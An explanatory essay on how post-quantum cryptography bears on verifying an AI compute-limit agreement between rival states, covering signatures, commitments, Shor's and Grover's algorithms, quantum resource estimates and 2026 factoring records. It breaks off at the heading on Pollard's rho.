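# Post-quantum cryptography and the long-run security of AI agreement verification

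## What cryptography does in checking an AI agreement

States that sign an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to check that the others are keeping to it, which the arms control literature calls verification. This is harder for AI than for missiles or uranium because inspectors must check what a computer chip has calculated, and a calculation leaves nothing physical to measure (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, 2025). Many proposals therefore use cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and showing where it came from. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists audit trails that resist falsification and hardware that provides evidence of what AI developers do.

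Nearly all of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that they can't be solved quickly. A large quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states, would solve some of them quickly, and a new algorithm for ordinary computers might do the same for others. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand quantum computers as well. An agreement may stay in force for decades, so it matters which parts of its verification would still work if some of these problems were solved in that time.

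### A compute limit between two rivals

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will carry out a training run above a fixed amount of computation. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model's weights, a very large file of numbers. No such agreement exists. The United States and China left their May 2026 summit in Beijing with a plan for talks on AI safety, but the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing had announced the talks as a formal outcome and Washington had issued no matching statement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from both countries, finds that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others and calls for more research and testing.

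The outline of the example comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which examines how the United States and China could check a ban on large training runs. Each state would check the other, but the mechanics are easier to follow in one direction, so here A is the prover, which has to show its compliance, and B is the verifier. Both terms come from *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions.

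State A first declares its AI chips, and state B's inspectors count them. A registry lists each chip with a public key, and the matching private key is stored inside the chip. Each chip then sends B signed reports of how long it ran and what program it ran. A's developers also commit to records of the code, the data and the intermediate weights from every large job. B later picks some of these jobs and tests whether the records are accurate. It can have part of a job re-run in a data centre that both sides trust, or check a mathematical proof that came with the record. B may never see the weights, because they would give it a copy of the model.

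B takes the total hours that A's chips could have worked and subtracts the hours used by work that A has declared and B has confirmed. If almost no hours remain, A had too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and others, builds its framework on the same idea.

A hypothetical example shows how complete B's accounting must be. Suppose the limit is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 per hour. A run at the limit then takes about 70 million chip-hours. If A has a million registered chips, they supply 8.76 billion chip-hours in a year, so B must account for more than 99.2% of them to rule out a forbidden run spread thinly over the year. About 8,000 chips working all year could complete such a run. If A could forge the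 reports from those chips, less than 1% of the total, it could exceed the limit without creating a discrepancy in B's accounting.

The sum does not include chips that A never registered. B has to look for those through the supply chain, the power grid and its own intelligence services, and cryptography is little help in that search.

### Six tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, often 256 bits long. It should be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Changing a single number in a file of weights gives a completely different hash. B can therefore store 32 bytes instead of several terabytes and still recognise the file if it appears again.

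A commitment fixes data without revealing it, so that its owner can reveal it later and someone else can check that it hasn't changed. In the simplest version, A's developer hashes a training record together with a random number and sends B the result. The random number stops B from guessing the record and testing the guess against the hash. Once B holds the hash, A can no longer rewrite the history of a training run after learning which part B wants to see. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose a similar approach to arms control in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. A state would commit to its full weapons declaration at the outset and reveal it piece by piece as inspections and diplomacy advance. Their worked case is North Korea.

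A digital signature is a tag made with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. A signature on a usage report shows that the report came from a holder of the chip's key and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the report is true or that the key is still in the chip. Scher and Thiergart single out key extraction as a danger for chips that report their own location, because whoever extracts the key can make the chip appear to be anywhere. Harack and colleagues describe signing as encrypting a hash with the secret key. That roughly describes RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, but not elliptic curve signatures or the main post-quantum replacements.

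Attestation is a signed report by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. It partly fills the gap left by a signature alone, because B learns that the program doing the counting is the one both states approved. Attestation depends on the chip's root of trust, the keys and code fixed in the chip that all its later security checks rely on. It is the most common component of what the governance literature calls hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips that report on or limit how owners use the chips.

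Key exchange lets two parties agree on a shared secret over an open channel. When A sends a training record to the trusted data centre for re-running, A and the data centre first exchange keys, then use the shared secret to encrypt the record with a faster method. Key exchange protects A, unlike the other tools on this list, which produce evidence for B.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A could use one to show that a training record it has committed to adds up to fewer operations than the limit, and B would learn only that. This method comes closest to what both states want, but it is also the least ready. Such proofs still take a great deal of computation for AI systems, and Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect only narrow uses without a breakthrough. Until then, verification has to rely mostly on re-running samples.

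### How strong the tools are

Cryptographers express the strength of a method as a security level, the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the best known attack needs. A level of 128 bits means about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that took 10^18 steps a second would need about ten trillion years. An attack that halved the level to 64 bits would divide the work by 2^64, and the same machine would finish in 18 seconds.

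The number in an algorithm's name often differs from its security level. P-256 and Curve25519, two widely used forms of elliptic curve cryptography, have keys of about 256 bits but a security level near 128, because the best published attack for ordinary computers takes only about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) aims for a 256-bit security level in its rules for national security systems, which is much stronger than what a 256-bit elliptic curve key provides.

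The words "best known" in the definition matter because a security level reflects only published knowledge. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many public-key schemes, cryptographers can show that an efficient attack would yield an efficient way of solving a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains an open question. Security of this kind is computational, meaning that it holds against attackers with limited computing power, assuming no shortcut exists. The security level can drop suddenly if a shortcut is published, and a state that finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

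Unconditional security holds against unlimited computing power. The classic example is the one-time pad, which combines each bit of a message with a secret random bit used only once. Every message of the same length fits the encrypted text equally well, so computing power doesn't help an eavesdropper. The secret key must be as long as the message, and somebody has to deliver it in advance. *Quantum-Secure-By-Construction (QSC)* (2026), a design for protecting networks of AI agents, also classes quantum key distribution as unconditionally secure. That technique establishes keys by sending quantum signals and needs special equipment at both ends.

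Neither method helps with the usage reports in the example. A public-key signature can never be unconditionally secure, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try signatures until one passed the public check. As long as B relies on public keys to recognise A's chips, part of the agreement depends on unproven mathematical assumptions.

### What a later break undoes

Say that the agreement enters into force in 2027 and that in 2037 somebody breaks the public-key algorithms it uses.

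Even secrets sent on the first day can be exposed. Anyone who recorded A's encrypted traffic in 2027 and kept the recording can now work out the exchanged keys and read the traffic, and A has no way to get the data back. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". In a December 2026 advisory quoted by Valsorda, the NSA warned that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose.

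The break affects signatures differently. From 2037 a forger can sign usage reports in the name of any chip, including reports dated 2028. But if B checked a report in 2028, when nobody could forge one, B still knows that the report was genuine. The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction between encryption and authentication: an authentication is sound if the algorithm and keys were secure when it took place.

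This holds only if the time of the check can be established. B may trust its own memory of what it checked in 2028, but an international body judging a dispute in 2040 cannot rely on that memory, and by then a genuine report and a fresh forgery with an old date look alike. B needs a record of the date that does not depend on the broken algorithm. *PACTs* (2026), a proposal from the investment firm Paradigm for protecting Bitcoin holdings, shows how this can work. An owner signs a message today and records a hash of the signature in a public ledger. After quantum computers arrive, anyone might be able to derive the owner's secret key, but only the true owner can produce a signature whose hash was already in the ledger.

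If the prover is a state with its own codebreakers, it may be able to break the cryptography years before anybody publishes an attack. A check from 2034 proves little if the state had a method in 2033, even if no attack was public.

Commitments are also vulnerable to later breaks, because time passes between making one and opening it. If the hash function is broken in that interval, A may be able to invent a training record and pass it off as the one it originally committed to. A hash-based commitment would remain secure if only elliptic-curve cryptography were broken.

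| What exists when the break comes | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, encrypted with keys from the broken exchange | Whoever kept the recording can read it |
| Signed usage reports that B has not checked | B can no longer tell them from forgeries |
| Reports that B checked earlier, with a date it can prove | The result stands |
| A commitment that A has not opened, if its hash function fails | A may be able to open it to false data |
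| A commitment that A opened and B checked earlier, with a date it can prove | The result stands |

### How long the guarantees have to last

Large cloud companies write off their servers over roughly five or six years, though the chips can last longer. Military buyers keep equipment much longer, and Hurst thinks this partly explains the NSA's urgency, since the owners of national security systems may have to run them for decades. Arms control agreements outlast several generations of AI chips. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was signed in 1987 and ended in 2019, and New START ran from 2011 to February 2026.

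How long information stays sensitive depends on what it is. Weights lose much of their commercial value once better models are on sale, and Harack and colleagues suggest that a registry might publish training algorithms a few years after their submission, provided that open models have caught up. Records of how A's armed forces used their chips may stay sensitive for decades. The United States normally declassifies its secret papers automatically after 25 years, and it keeps some closed for longer.

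The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the comparison into an inequality. Let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the years it takes to replace the algorithm, and Z the years until somebody can break it. If X + Y is greater than Z, some secrets will come out too early. In the example, suppose X is 25 and Y is six, one full generation of chips. Data that A sends in the sixth year, still under the old algorithm, must remain secret until year 31. If B checks a usage report on arrival and dates it securely, the signature algorithm has to hold only for the six years of the changeover. The same chip may carry both algorithms, but the encryption has to last about five times as long as the signature algorithm. Commitments fall somewhere in between, depending on how long A may wait before opening them.

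On these figures, A should replace its key exchange first. Valsorda gives ordinary operators the same order of priority, but adds that post-quantum authentication should no longer be postponed. A six-year changeover would finish too late if the break came in the second year.

### The Oxford report and the long run

Harack and colleagues present cryptography as one reason AI verification may prove easier than historical arms control. They argue that cryptographic claims can be at least as reliable in practice as physical ones, given how much of the world's business already depends on cryptography.

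Their section on cryptography covers long-run security in only one sentence and a footnote. They expect the concepts to adapt to a world with quantum computers. In the footnote, they add that individual algorithms will probably need replacing, that the wider world is making this change anyway, and that the extra computation will be minor next to the scale of AI systems. In a footnote to an appendix, they describe "harvest now, decrypt later" and acknowledge that the most common encryption schemes do not resist it. The research priorities in the closing chapter include hardware roots of trust, neutral data centres and zero-knowledge proofs, but not post-quantum security.

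The expectation about concepts is reasonable, since post-quantum signatures and key exchange already exist. But an agreement depends on particular algorithms in chips now in use, and on commitments that A made years ago. The computation required is probably the easiest part of a replacement. The footnote doesn't cover the harder parts, which are reaching a million installed chips, persuading a rival to trust the new algorithm, and deciding what the old records are still worth as evidence.

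Harack and colleagues suggest one precaution for commitments that need extreme credibility, which is to use several hash functions in parallel. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies a similar idea to arms control and combines an American family of hash functions with a Russian one, partly for political reasons. If A publishes a separate hash from each function, it can cheat only by defeating all of them at once. But a flaw in any one of the functions might let B learn something about the hidden record, so Harack and colleagues limit the suggestion to modern, well-designed functions.

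## How a quantum computer breaks RSA and elliptic curves

Most public-key cryptography in use today depends on the difficulty of one of two mathematical problems. RSA uses the factoring of large numbers, and elliptic curve cryptography uses the discrete logarithm problem. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that solves both quickly on a quantum computer. Nobody has yet built a machine large enough to run it on real keys. The number of years until somebody does is the Z in Mosca's inequality.

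### Factoring by finding a period

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and no known method for ordinary computers can factor it in a reasonable time.

Shor turned factoring into the task of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor N = 21, for example, we choose a base that shares no factor with it, say 2, then divide each power of 2 by 21 and keep only the remainder. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the sequence starts again. Its period is 6, so 2^6 − 1, or 63, is a multiple of 21. Because 6 is even, 63 splits into (2^3 − 1) × (2^3 + 1), or 7 × 9. Since 21 divides this product but neither 7 nor 9, each of them must share a factor with 21. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3, which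 gives 21 = 7 × 3. An ordinary computer finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

Some bases fail to reveal the factors of 21. The powers of 4 leave remainders 4, 16 and 1 when divided by 21, so the period is 3, which is odd and can't be split into two equal whole numbers. Base 5 has period 6, but 5^3 + 1 is 126, a multiple of 21, so the greatest common divisors are just 1 and 21. For the kind of number RSA uses, a random base works at least half the time (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*), so a few tries are enough.

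Only the search for the period needs a quantum computer. For RSA-2048, the period can be about as large as N, so no machine could find it by writing out the sequence until it repeats.

Nine ordinary bits hold one number from 0 to 511, while a register of nine qubits can hold a superposition of all 512. Each number in the superposition has an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability that a measurement returns that number. To factor 21, the machine prepares an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 511 and calculates the matching remainders for all of them at once in a second register. This step achieves little by itself, because a measurement at this point would return one random exponent and destroy the rest.

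The useful information is the spacing between exponents that leave the same remainder. Those that leave remainder 8, for example, are 3, 9, 15, 21 and so on, always six apart. The quantum Fourier transform turns that spacing into something a measurement can reveal. For each possible outcome, it adds up contributions from all these exponents. Each contribution has a direction, like the hand of a clock, that turns by a fixed angle from one exponent to the next, and the angle depends on the outcome. When the angle is close to a whole number of full turns, the contributions line up and reinforce each other. Otherwise they mostly cancel. The likely outcomes are therefore the whole numbers nearest to multiples of 512/6, which are 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427.

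Suppose the machine returns 427. The fraction 427/512 is about 0.834, and the closest fraction with a denominator below 21 is 5/6, so the period is 6. An outcome of 171 would give 1/3 and suggest a period of 3, but 2^3 does not leave remainder 1, so the operator would run the machine again. The register has nine qubits, which give 512 exponents, because the number of exponents should be at least N², here 441, so that the measured value identifies the right fraction.

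Most of the work goes into calculating the powers. An ordinary computer works out the base raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in advance, and each exponent qubit then controls multiplication by one of these constants. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so doubling the length of an RSA key means the attack needs only about eight times as many steps. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that the attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256 work.

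### The same idea on an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve has a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. A user takes a public starting point G, picks a secret number d, and publishes Q, which is G added to itself d times. The discrete logarithm problem is to find d given G and Q.

Shor's method uses two registers, a and b, and calculates a copies of G minus b copies of Q. Since Q is d copies of G, where d is the secret, the result is a − bd copies of G. This result stays the same whenever a rises by d and b rises by 1, so it repeats across the grid of a and b values in a direction that depends on d. Applying the quantum Fourier transform to both registers gives a pair of numbers that satisfies a simple equation in d. In a toy group of seven points with d = 3, a run might return 2 and 1, which means that 2d + 1 is a multiple of 7, so d must be 3. The procedure is the same on a real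 256-bit curve, where the group has about 2^256 points.

Ordinary computers have good shortcuts for factoring, so RSA needs long keys. The known attacks on elliptic curves are slower, so 256 bits are enough, and cryptographers consider such a key safer than RSA-2048. Andersen and Greplova (2026) explain in *Expert commentary* that the elliptic-curve key is the easier one for a quantum computer to break, because the work Shor's algorithm requires depends mainly on the length of the numbers.

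Pappalardo and colleagues at the French company Alice & Bob estimate that the same hypothetical machine would take just over three days to break RSA-2048 and about an hour to break the curve. RSA-2048 takes longer because each run needs about 13 times as many demanding operations, and the attack takes nine or ten runs where the curve usually takes one. The two attacks need almost the same number of error-corrected qubits, 1,433 and 1,462, because recent versions of the RSA attack save memory by repeating shorter runs.

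Moving to a larger curve would not help much. By the cube rule, breaking P-384 takes about three and a half times as many operations as breaking P-256. The problem also affects hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, lists firmware updates and secure boot among the functions that rely on elliptic curves.

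### Grover's algorithm, symmetric keys and hashes

Once two parties have exchanged keys, they encrypt their data with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key on both sides. AES and the standard hash functions have no known hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find. The main quantum threat to them is a search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996.

With four possible keys, one of them correct, each key starts with amplitude 1/2. A round of Grover's algorithm first flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude, to −1/2, which brings the average of the four to 1/4. It then reflects every amplitude about this average, which takes the three wrong keys to 0 and the correct one to 1. With N keys, each round adds only a little to the correct amplitude, and the search takes about 0.8 × √N rounds, whereas an ordinary search tries N/2 keys on average.

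In theory, Grover's algorithm halves the security level of a symmetric key, so AES with a 128-bit key would fall in about 2^64 rounds. Ordinary computers have completed calculations of that size by sharing the work, but Grover's rounds have to run one after another on the same quantum state, and each includes a full calculation of the cipher on error-corrected qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) allows the control electronics 10 microseconds for a single reaction. Even if a whole round took only that long, the search would last about 4.6 million years.

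A million ordinary computers finish a key search a million times sooner than one does, but a million quantum computers that each search a millionth of the keys finish only a thousand times sooner, because the time a quantum search takes grows with the square root of the number of keys. Christof Zalka proved in 1999 that no other way of sharing the search does better. Cutting the search from 4.6 million years to one year would take about 21 trillion machines. A 256-bit key puts the attack out of reach even on the theoretical count.

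The result for hashes is similar. Grover's algorithm needs about 2^128 rounds to find an input that matches a given 256-bit hash. A collision is the greater danger for a commitment, because A could prepare two training records with the same hash before it commits and decide later which to open. An ordinary computer finds a collision in about 2^128 steps. A quantum method from 1998 reduces the count to about 2^85, but it needs a memory of about 2^85 entries that the machine can read in superposition, and nobody knows how to build such a memory. A 256-bit hash therefore keeps a security level near 128 bits. Babbush and colleagues similarly consider Bitcoin mining, a race to find inputs with unusual hashes, immune to attacks with Grover's algorithm.

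In the example, then, the hashes in B's files and any symmetric keys delivered by hand would survive a large quantum computer.

### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is an actual device, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom. Good ones fail about once in every thousand operations. Shor's algorithm on a 256-bit curve takes tens of millions of Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, so without error correction the run would fail almost at once.

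Engineers therefore spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check these for errors without reading the information. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, adding more physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. The most studied scheme, the surface code, arranges the qubits in a flat grid where each interacts only with its neighbours.

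Gidney, who works at Google, calculates how many physical qubits this requires for RSA-2048. One run lasts about 12 hours, with a round of checks every microsecond, and uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits, so there are roughly 7 × 10^13 chances for a logical error. He therefore designs for one error per 10^15 chances, which gives each run a 93% chance of finishing without one. At that error rate, a logical qubit in active use needs 1,352 physical qubits, and one in dense storage needs 430. The 1,280 logical qubits in storage, the 131 in use and a work area for the Toffoli gates need 897,864 physical qubits in total, which he rounds up to a million.

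Newer schemes called quantum LDPC codes need far fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes codes that store more than a thousand logical qubits using three to four physical qubits for each. But these codes require links between distant qubits, which are hard to make on a chip.

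### What the published estimates assume

Three of the estimates for RSA-2048 assume the same hardware, a flat grid of superconducting qubits. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate at about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced it to 20 million, and Gidney reduced it to under one million in May 2025. Much of the latest reduction came from a change in the arithmetic. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found that calculating the powers approximately takes far fewer qubits. Their method needed a thousand times as many operations as earlier ones, and Gidney cut that to about twice as many. He sees no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten unless the hardware assumptions change.

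The 2026 estimates do change them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, uses LDPC codes on fast qubits and gives an estimate of fewer than 100,000 qubits. Babbush and colleagues object that this design needs up to ten links per qubit, some of them crossing, and that its codes still lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out where errors have occurred. Cain and colleagues, most of them at the start-up Oratomic, use atoms that lasers hold in place and move around, and estimate that they need only about 10,000. Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. For RSA-2048, they assume that the suppressed kind strikes a qubit about once a century, which is far less often than anything measured so far. If it struck about once an hour, their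 machine would need roughly twice as many qubits.

For a 256-bit curve, Babbush and colleagues estimate that an attack needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on the same flat grid. They withheld their circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist. IonQ, which builds computers from electrically trapped ions, estimates about 20,000 qubits for the same task. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), each attempt would have a 41% to 63% chance of success, and the ions would have to be ten times as accurate as the qubits in Google's estimate.

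| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Fast qubits with longer links |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
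| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About an hour | Cat qubits |
| IonQ | 256-bit curve | About 20,000 | Under 26 days per attempt | Trapped ions |

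Comparing the 2012 estimate of a billion qubits with the 2026 estimate of 10,000 is misleading, because the 10,000-qubit design would take years to run. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the time at three years for a 256-bit curve and 120 years for RSA-2048. Oratomic's design uses atoms, which take about a millisecond for each round of error correction, while superconducting circuits take about a microsecond. Webster and colleagues calculated that at the slower pace, their own design would need 2.7 million qubits to factor RSA-2048 in a month with the accuracy typical of trapped ions, and 9.5 million with that of neutral atoms. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), which appeared two months after Oratomic's paper, also assumed atoms and used about fifty times as many as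 Oratomic's smallest design.

Running time matters a lot in the compute-limit example because A would need to forge reports from about 8,000 chips. At 18 minutes per key, Google's hypothetical machine could extract 8,000 keys in 100 days. The 26,000-atom machine, at ten days per key, would take more than two centuries. That machine would still be useful against a single key that many chips rely on, such as the one that signs their firmware. Google points out that signature keys tend to last longer than encryption keys, which makes them attractive targets while time on quantum computers is scarce.

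The estimated resources needed to break elliptic curves are still falling, and Google's withholding of its circuits did little to slow this. By June 2026, three months after Google's paper, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had openly described how to get similar results with slightly fewer gates. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports an open design from October for adding two points, the main step of the attack, that uses 893 logical qubits and stays within Google's gate count. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a published attack that uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates, compared with 70 million for Google's version with about as many qubits.

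Guang and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could use a less reliable machine by splitting the attack into many short runs. They measure the size of a run as its number of logical qubits times its number of gates, which determines how rare errors must be. They prove that splitting alone cannot halve the largest run if the total work is limited to ten times the original. Adding more efficient arithmetic shrinks the largest run by nearly a factor of four, but the attack then takes 102 runs. That would ease the demands on the hardware, but a machine that falls short by a factor of a thousand still could not carry out the attack.

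### The machines of late 2026

Willow, Google's best processor in the spring of 2026, has 105 physical qubits. Neutral-atom machines have computed with up to 500, and one laboratory has trapped 6,100 atoms but not yet used them to calculate. Oratomic's 10,000 looks close in raw numbers, but Andersen and Greplova, two physicists in the Netherlands, think speed, stability and control are harder problems for atoms than the number of qubits. For chips, they think the main challenge is getting from a few hundred qubits to the required number. Gidney's estimate also assumes that every qubit on the grid works, and Ivezic argues in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026) that defective ones would increase the resources needed.

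Counts of logical qubits are harder to compare, because the term covers very different levels of protection against errors. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the American company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms in September 2026, using a code that could detect errors but not correct them. In November, Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion machines, and the bank JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. They did not establish full fault tolerance, meaning protection against errors at every step, according to *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026). In December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reported a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would take ordinary supercomputers years.

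An attack on a 256-bit curve needs roughly 17 times as many logical qubits as that, or about 1,200, and the gap in reliability is much wider. Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction* that Quantinuum's Helios machine reached a record-low failure rate of one in 200,000. Gidney's plan for RSA-2048 allows one logical error in 10^15. The two rates may not use the same unit, but the gap is many orders of magnitude either way. It may close faster than one would expect from these figures, because once a machine is below the threshold, each increase in the size of the code multiplies its reliability.

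Quantum computer makers would close the gap within a decade if they met their roadmaps. In 2025 IBM announced Starling, a machine planned for 2029 with 200 logical qubits and runs of 100 million gates, and Blue Jay, planned for 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits and runs of a billion gates. IonQ announced plans the same year for two million physical qubits by 2030. Based on these specifications, Blue Jay looks large enough to attack a 256-bit curve, but Starling is too small. Blue Jay might still be unable to break RSA-2048, because each run of the attack takes about 760 million Toffoli gates, and each Toffoli gate takes several simpler gates. The roadmaps are company targets, written partly for investors.

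B could watch for an intermediate milestone. Pappalardo and colleagues propose using a quantum computer to solve a 512-bit discrete logarithm. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but it would test every component of the quantum attack on RSA-2048. It needs 208 logical qubits, about the size of Starling. They prefer it to factoring a small number because some of those components make no difference in that test. But the warning might come late, because Google's researchers caution against expecting processors to grow steadily when progress depends on overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. B would also get no warning if a state ran the test in secret.

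### When a code-breaking machine might exist

In 2024 Michele Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed 32 experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. On average, the experts gave a 19% to 34% chance, depending on how one reads their answers, that a machine able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours would exist within ten years. They answered before the estimates of 2025 and 2026 appeared, so a new survey would probably give higher figures. The 24-hour limit is also strict, since it excludes Gidney's million-qubit machine, which would take about five days but would still be fast enough to steal a firmware key.

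Gidney does not expect large enough quantum computers to exist by 2030. He still supports NIST's draft timetable, which would discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, because, in his words, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving its major systems to post-quantum cryptography. Pappalardo and colleagues think RSA-2048 will become a practical test for quantum computers in "a few years", though their employer is trying to build a quantum computer.

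The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for about twenty years that noise in quantum devices will prevent error correction from ever working at scale. Recent experiments count against this, including one cited by Cain and colleagues in which an atomic machine ran at half the threshold error rate. But nobody has tested error correction on a thousand logical qubits. In 2025, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus showed that published records for quantum factoring relied on numbers chosen to be easy, and reproduced them with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. Their criticism of those records is fair, but the records are little help in predicting what future machines can do, because running Shor's algorithm at a useful size depends on having enough error correction.

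The parties to an agreement don't have to settle this dispute, because the consequences of being wrong are very different for the two sides. If the sceptics are right, A and B will have spent money replacing algorithms that would have stayed secure. If IBM keeps to its roadmap, Blue Jay will arrive in 2033. Under a 2027 agreement with a six-year changeover, A and B would retire their last elliptic curve signatures that same year, and the data A had encrypted by then would still be sensitive.

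## Attacks on today's cryptography that need no quantum computer

Ordinary computers can also attack RSA and elliptic curves, though the best public methods are far too slow against the key sizes in common use. A faster method would give less warning than a quantum computer, because whoever found it could run it on machines that already exist. In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they did not say which cryptography.

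### Factoring with the number field sieve

The fastest public method for factoring a large RSA number is the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. It looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. To factor 1,649, for example, we can square numbers just above its square root. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². Since dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114, the squares 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, so 1,649 divides their difference, which is 34 × 194. The greatest common divisors of 1,649 with 34 and with 194 are its two prime factors, 17 and 97.

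The remainders 32 and 200 are useful because they factor into very small primes, 2^5 and 2^3 × 5^2, and multiplying them makes every exponent even. Dividing 42² leaves 115, or 5 × 23, which is no help without another remainder divisible by 23. When N has hundreds of digits, hardly any remainders factor into small primes, so the attacker must test a vast number of candidates. The number field sieve does part of the arithmetic in a second number system, which keeps the candidates smaller and so more likely to factor into small primes. Thousands of computers can share this search. Closely connected machines then solve a system of equations with hundreds of millions of unknowns to find a combination in which every exponent is even.

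The method takes roughly e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps. This growth is called subexponential because it is slower than any exponential function of the key length, but faster than any fixed power of it. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one. These ratios are rough because the formula omits a correction that matters at practical sizes. Standards bodies rate RSA-2048 at about 112 bits of security and RSA-3072 at about 128.

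### The factoring records of September 2026

From 2020 until the summer of 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. That calculation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition broke the record on 3 September by factoring an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke it again on 19 September by factoring an 896-bit number with the company's model, Claude.

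By the formula, the 896-bit number needed six or seven times as much work to factor as the 829-bit one. The agents factored it by adapting existing open-source programs to graphics processors and running them on idle machines. This engineering advance did not change how the work grows with key length.

Weis concluded that many organisations with large fleets of data-centre processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. This is plausible if breaking such a key takes only about 30 times as much work as a calculation that ran on spare capacity. US standards have ruled out new signatures with 1,024-bit keys since 2014, but old devices may still contain them, and B's inspectors should treat any such keys they find as broken. Breaking RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work as the latest record, so it is still far out of reach.

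### Pollard's rho

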